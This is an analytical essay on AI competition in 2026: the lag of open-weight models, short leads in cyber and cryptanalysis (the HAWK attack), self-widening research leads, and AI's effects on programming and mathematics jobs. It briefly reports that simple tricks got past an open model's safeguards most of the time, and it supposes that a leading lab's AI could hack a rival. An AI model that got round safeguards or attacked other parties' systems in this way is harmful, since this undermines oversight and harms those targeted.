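A falling price helps a rival only if someone will sell to it. *Open-weight* models offer more secure access, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and the developer can't take them back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model overall, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one. On its own index,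 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag for hacking and related skills is six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may exaggerate the gap a little if companies that host open models run them badly. The figures also count the lag only from a closed model's public release. If the developer used the model internally for three months first, Raschka's 93 days would become about six months.

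The best closed models aren't very rare either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives models' ratings, based on users' votes, on a scale like the one used for chess players. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic in first place from OpenAI in fourth, so users would have preferred Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index, with Google close behind.

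Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that investors now worry about AI models becoming a commodity, because open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried for the leading companies. He points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that their newest models are cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so the companies can compete on price as well as quality.

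### What the leaders can keep to themselves

The leading companies also have unreleased models, which outsiders can't rent at any price. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing such models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Companies can also sell a model while holding back some of its uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos. So a capability that any programmer can buy can still be scarce for someone who wants to break into a network.

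Governments can restrict access to advanced AI chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had rented such chips abroad because they couldn't import them. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rented chips entirely.

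Computing power is probably the hardest part of AI to copy, because a data centre takes years to build, while a downloaded model can be copied in hours. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that one of Huawei's AI data centres in China has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though this doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total capacity. The chip rule may also lengthen the lag for open models, since the best ones are Chinese.

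Each new AI capability therefore seems to pass Barney's test for a few months and then fail it. A company could still stay ahead for years by developing new capabilities before rivals match its existing ones. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes the best closed models as continually enabling more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If so, the lasting resource is the chips, staff and money that produce the next model, rather than any particular model.

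### The length of a lead and the speed of use

How much a lead of a few months helps depends on how quickly the holder can act. Suppose a country's power and telephone networks contain 1,000 unknown flaws, and the country gets an AI that can find them L months before a hostile rival gets the same AI. The country spends P months hiring staff, getting permission and connecting the AI to the networks, then finds and repairs 30% of the remaining flaws each month. When the rival gets the AI, 1,000 × 0.7^(L − P) flaws remain, or all 1,000 if preparation takes longer than the lead.

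| Lead over the rival | Flaws left after one month's preparation | Flaws left after six months' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 343 | 1,000 |
| 7 months | 118 | 700 |
| 12 months | 20 | 118 |

A country that prepares quickly gets more from a four-month lead than a slow one gets from a seven-month lead. The slow country needs a year's lead to do as well as the fast one does with seven months. Brown and Hagel made essentially the same point in their reply to Carr, since the two countries have the same AI and differ only in how they organise its use.

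But an attacker may need only one flaw. If 118 remain and the rival also finds 30% of them in its first month, it will have about 35 ways in. The leader could instead use its months ahead to break into the rival's networks and steal weapon designs, which it would keep after the lead ended. A short lead is worth much more if the gains from it are permanent, as the Allies' victory was in the case of Colossus.

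Anthropic tried the defensive version in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, only to organisations it trusted to defend important systems. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found more than 10,000 flaws. By late September, five months after Anthropic announced its model, the Chinese company Z.ai had released an open-weight one, GLM-5.3, with similarly strong abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.)

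Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack on Firefox from a fix that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The defenders' lead is therefore the gap between the two models minus the time people take to get updates.

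### The attack on HAWK

The attack on HAWK illustrates how quickly a holder can use such a capability. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The US standards agency NIST was considering it among several methods meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found and verified a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

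HAWK's security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could roughly halve the bits of security. Mythos found a way to obtain such a symmetry. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving 128-bit security cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, its square root. For the smallest version of HAWK, a test version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

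The larger versions of HAWK, which people would have used in practice, remained too hard to break. But its designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, and small size was one of its main attractions. They withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack (Saarinen 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*).

Others were close behind. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum mentions a researcher who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different route, in a draft dated 17 July. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its own attack in June, so its lead over this researcher was at least 17 days, and perhaps several weeks longer. Seventeen days is almost seven times the 60 hours that Mythos needed. Someone with $10 million could have run 100 projects of the same size at once and finished them all before anyone else had the first result,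 though many would probably have found nothing.

Someone who kept such a capability secret would also have to work out which of its results were correct. The HAWK attack was easy to check, because the program either recovers a key or doesn't. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that checking is now the bottleneck in this kind of research. A lead of a few weeks could easily run out before the checking was done.

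A spy would have gained little from breaking HAWK, since nobody was using it. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are more serious because they affect cryptography already in use, though not NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. The two companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They reported the problem to the US government and now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

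Suppose comparable models reached the public in January 2027 and open-weight ones followed six or seven months later, the same lag as for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI would have replaced their cryptography by then, but an organisation that planned to take several years would not. New cryptography also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. If breaking their encryption became practical, even a brief lead could let its holder read years of other people's secrets.

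The two companies made these discoveries separately, so neither could have counted on being the only one to know. Two holders can still have an advantage over other rivals if both keep the discovery secret, and such secrecy can last for decades. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s.

### Leads that might widen themselves

The ability to do AI research may be an exception to all this. A laboratory whose AI systems were the best at research could use them to build even better ones, whereas a better code-breaking machine doesn't help its owner build the next one. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, while the nearest competitor was months behind, one project could complete that transition before any other had begun it.

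Such a lead can widen in ability without widening in time. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips and methods, and each one's progress depends only on how good its own AI already is. If one starts six months after the other, it repeats the leader's progress and stays six months behind. But the gap in ability grows if progress speeds up. If ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the ratio is four, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 64.

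For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader would need something the follower can't get when it reaches the same stage. The leader might use profits from its better AI to buy up scarce chips, for example, or its AI might be good enough at hacking to disrupt the other laboratory's work.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Followers don't have to repeat all the leader's research, since staff change jobs, researchers publish, and a rival can train its own model on the answers of a publicly available one. Much of the work is also experiments that need time on expensive chips. If these take up 40% of the time in each research project, AI that did everything else instantly would make research only two and a half times faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research and development, although partial automation can already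 speed it up.

The dependence on chips is less reassuring if the leader also has most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A follower with the same ideas but a tenth of the chips would fall further behind within months.

So far the lag between public models shows no clear sign of growing. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. This is evidence against a widening lead, measured in time. It doesn't rule out a growing difference in ability, because the lag would also stay constant in the example of the two equal laboratories. The data also exclude unreleased models, where a self-widening lead would probably appear first. Outsiders could detect such a lead only if they knew when each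 laboratory's internal models reached a given level, and companies don't regularly publish those dates.

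## Which view fits programming and mathematics so far?

AI research depends heavily on programming and mathematics, and AI has recently improved faster at these two skills than at most others. They are good current tests of the three views because many people work in software and AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics during 2026.

### What each view predicts

If skills simply become cheap once computers master them, as arithmetic did, the same should happen to writing code and proving theorems. People whose main skill is one of these should earn less or find fewer openings. The remaining human work should be long-range decisions, such as which product to build or which area of mathematics to develop. This view gives no clear prediction about total employment, which depends on how much more software customers want when it costs less.

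In Autor and Thompson's model, value moves to the work left to people. If that is right, the effect of AI that writes basic code depends on whether junior and senior programmers belong to one occupation. If they do, AI has removed the occupation's easier tasks, so there should be fewer openings for beginners and higher pay for people who can do the rest, as with accounting clerks. If junior programming is a separate occupation, AI has removed its hardest part, so more people should do it for less money, as with inventory clerks. Senior programmers should do well in both cases. In mathematics, the gains should go to people who are good at whatever AI does worst.

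The early years may look much the same whether or not general AI eventually takes the remaining work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time before they collapse. So higher pay for experts doesn't help us choose between the second and third views. A better test is how long people keep the work they move into.

### Jobs for young programmers

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. Exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, have many tasks that a language model could take over.

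In an update with the same title, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and a simpler measure. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

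Employers did this mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs actually fell.

Figures for programmers alone show the same pattern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports that job postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that American software listings have risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, but employment of young developers has fallen 20%. More encouragingly, 48% of British firms plan to expand in software, according to *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (The Global Recruiter, 2026). However, CodeYourFuture trains people for technology jobs, and firms don't always carry out their plans.

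The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in base pay since 2022 differed little between age groups or between more and less exposed occupations. Young software developers' pay did grow somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a while after ChatGPT's release, but as with the accounting clerks, the average may have risen only because it included fewer low-paid people. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs like senior programming, so the jump that Lichtenberg reports might not show up in these records.

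The number of young programmers has fallen while their pay has held steady, which looks more like what happened to accounting clerks than to inventory clerks. If AI had turned junior programming into a job that anyone could do, the number of juniors should have risen and their pay should have fallen. Neither has happened so far. But employers are often slow to cut pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this could be hiding a fall in the value of young workers' skills.

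### AI, interest rates and over-hiring

AI can't have caused all of the decline in programming jobs, because the decline started too early. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before. AI was bad at programming for nearly all of that time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that its score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

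Several other things had changed. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and software postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, making it more expensive for firms to expand. A change in American tax law also stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development straight away. Many students had chosen computing during the boom, so more graduates were competing for fewer jobs. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, and philosophy graduates are now more likely to have a job.

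Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed. The figure was 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference.

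That last result shows that over-hiring of programmers can't explain why other exposed occupations also took on fewer young people. But because the test leaves programmers out, it can't show how much of the decline among programmers came from over-hiring. The interest-rate test may also miss the effect of rates on software, because it measures sensitivity by the effects of rate changes before 2020, which fell mostly on industries that produce goods.

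The timing is better evidence that AI played a part. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and by November 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018–19 level. It then fell another 17 points, and kept falling even after interest rates had levelled off and begun to come down. If the end of a boom had been the only cause, the fall should have stopped at the 2018–19 level. The fall was also largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work themselves, and in the states that use Claude most.

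Two other results are reasons for caution. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about nine points. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case this adjustment hides part of AI's effect. A large government survey also shows a gap of only about two points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. This discrepancy matters less for programmers, because the two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, which include most software companies.

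AI has probably reduced hiring of young programmers, especially since 2024, but nobody has yet worked out how much of the decline it caused.

### What programmers do now

Hollingsworth and Forster report that Microsoft, Meta and Google are using AI to write a larger share of their code. The remaining work for programmers is to decide what the software should do, divide the work among AI systems, and review and test the results. Some beginners find work helping smaller firms start using AI. Jack Zemke, who had sent out hundreds of applications, got his first job at a civil engineering firm that wanted "essentially an evangelist" for AI.

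A survey described in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026) found that AI is fundamentally changing developers' work and that many developers are anxious about their careers. Payroll records can't show how far this change has gone, because they count people by job title. A programmer who has stopped writing code looks the same as one who still writes it all day. The records also can't show whether AI has started to take over the reviewing, which is what a supporter of the third view would most want to know.

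Experience seems to have some value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people learn on the job. But programmers get that knowledge by working as juniors, so firms that stop hiring beginners will run short of experienced reviewers in a decade or so, unless AI can do the reviewing by then.

### What AI proved in 2026

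In May, an OpenAI model refuted the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Erdős knew of arrangements with more, but he conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he thought possible.

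By August, solving open problems had become cheap. OpenAI's Astra model solved ten of them using computation that would have cost customers about $2,000, according to an announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once and soon withdrew three because of a sign error. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the results came from a single prompt.

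The Riemann hypothesis took much more human effort. The zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out, and in 1859 Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude over several months. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Alpöge set the direction and Claude came up with the key chain of argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

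The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. But there is no version that people can read. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge first put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had inflated the number as a joke and that the real length was 60,000. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

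### What mathematicians now find scarce

The mathematician Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a correct proof contributes little until other people have absorbed it. They have to simplify it, state it in its natural generality, connect it to other results and add it to the standard toolkit. Tao calls this "canonicalization". He expects it to be the slowest stage and the one where AI helps least, because it requires broad agreement among mathematicians. McBurnett reports that Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for explaining and refereeing. This is close to the second view, except that Tao is recommending the change as well as predicting it.

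People have already come to understand one major AI proof. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One of them called the implications "staggering".

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't count as one. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cares most that mathematics is reliable enough for science to depend on it. The code is clearly useful in Hales's sense, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them without knowing why it is true. De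 Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians will want to spend their time on.

Choosing problems also remains largely a human task, at least for the best-known results. Riemann and Erdős made their conjectures long before AI existed, and the October manuscripts dealt mainly with questions that people had left open. It's hard to tell whether AI could choose equally good problems, since a new question may take decades to prove fruitful.

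When OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, people argued heatedly over how much credit was due to the AI and how much to human mathematicians, according to De Toffoli and Duede. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how the mathematician Martin Hairer handles this problem. He traces the sources of an AI's argument, tries to find faults in it, rewrites it in his own words, and discloses AI's role if it affected the mathematics.

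None of this shows that explaining or choosing problems will pay better. Universities usually hire once a year and give tenure after several years, so the 2026 results have hardly had time to affect mathematicians' jobs.

### Will AI take over checking and explaining too?

Checking proofs used to be another scarce skill. Experts checked the May result by reading it. By August, OpenAI's model was producing Lean certificates for its own proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, after the first result, a certificate costs far less than a panel of experts.

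Writing a proof in Lean was slow, specialised work until this year. Buzzard was in the middle of a long project to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model finished first, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Now any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check a paper in Lean, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). AI also wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof.

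AI can also referee ordinary papers. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had found problems in the proof with AI's help.

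This is some of the best evidence for the third view so far. A forecaster who said in May that value would move from proving theorems to checking them would have been right for only a few months. Romero (2026) concludes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that mathematicians are watching their field die. Yates (2026) makes the narrower claim in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

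Romero's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has yet turned the Riemann proof into something readable, with or without AI. If an AI system did so within a year or two, explaining would look much less safe from automation. People who do mathematics to understand it would still have reason to continue, just as people still play chess, but perhaps fewer could make a living from it.

### Tests in programming and proofs in mathematics

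One part of checking has been harder to automate. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a proof that an AI has written in Lean:

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can largely answer the last three questions, but the first usually needs somebody who knows both Lean and the mathematics. For example, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

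Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was easier, because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's shared library. But a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

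Programmers also face the question of whether the formal requirements match what people want, but they have weaker tools for checking that software meets those requirements. They mostly run tests, which cover only some cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover every case. Huxiu reports that Amazon already uses Lean to verify some of its software. AI should make this much cheaper.

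But a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Programmers can write one for a rule such as "no customer can read another customer's files", but hardly for "the website is easy to use". Customers also change their minds once they see the product. So people may keep the job of reviewing software for longer than they kept the job of checking proofs, because software has vaguer goals, not because reviewing it takes more intelligence.

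### Predictions and observations

The evidence so far best fits the second view in programming. In mathematics, proofs now take less effort to produce, which fits the first view, and AI learned to check proofs early, which gives some support to the third.

| Prediction | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered skills become cheap: output costs less | AI writes a growing share of code | Ten open problems solved for about $2,000 |
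| Mastered skills become cheap: people who relied on them lose out | Fewer jobs for beginners, but no clear fall in base pay | Too early to judge |
| Value moves to remaining work: experienced people gain | Jobs for older workers in exposed occupations grew; senior pay reportedly rose | More esteem for explaining, if Tao gets his way; too early to judge jobs and pay |
| General AI takes the rest: people soon lose the new tasks too | Too early to judge for reviewing code | True of most formal checking; too early for explaining and choosing problems |
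| General AI takes the rest: experts' pay collapses | Not so far | Too early to judge |

The next age group may be the first to show whether experienced programmers are safe. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen five to seven points relative to the least exposed, depending on which firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues include, though only the larger figure is statistically clear. This decline doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing more experienced workers. People who failed to get a first job at 24 in 2023 are 27 now, so the gap would spread to older groups even if AI never improved. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow programmers who already had jobs in 2022 and see whether employers still want them.
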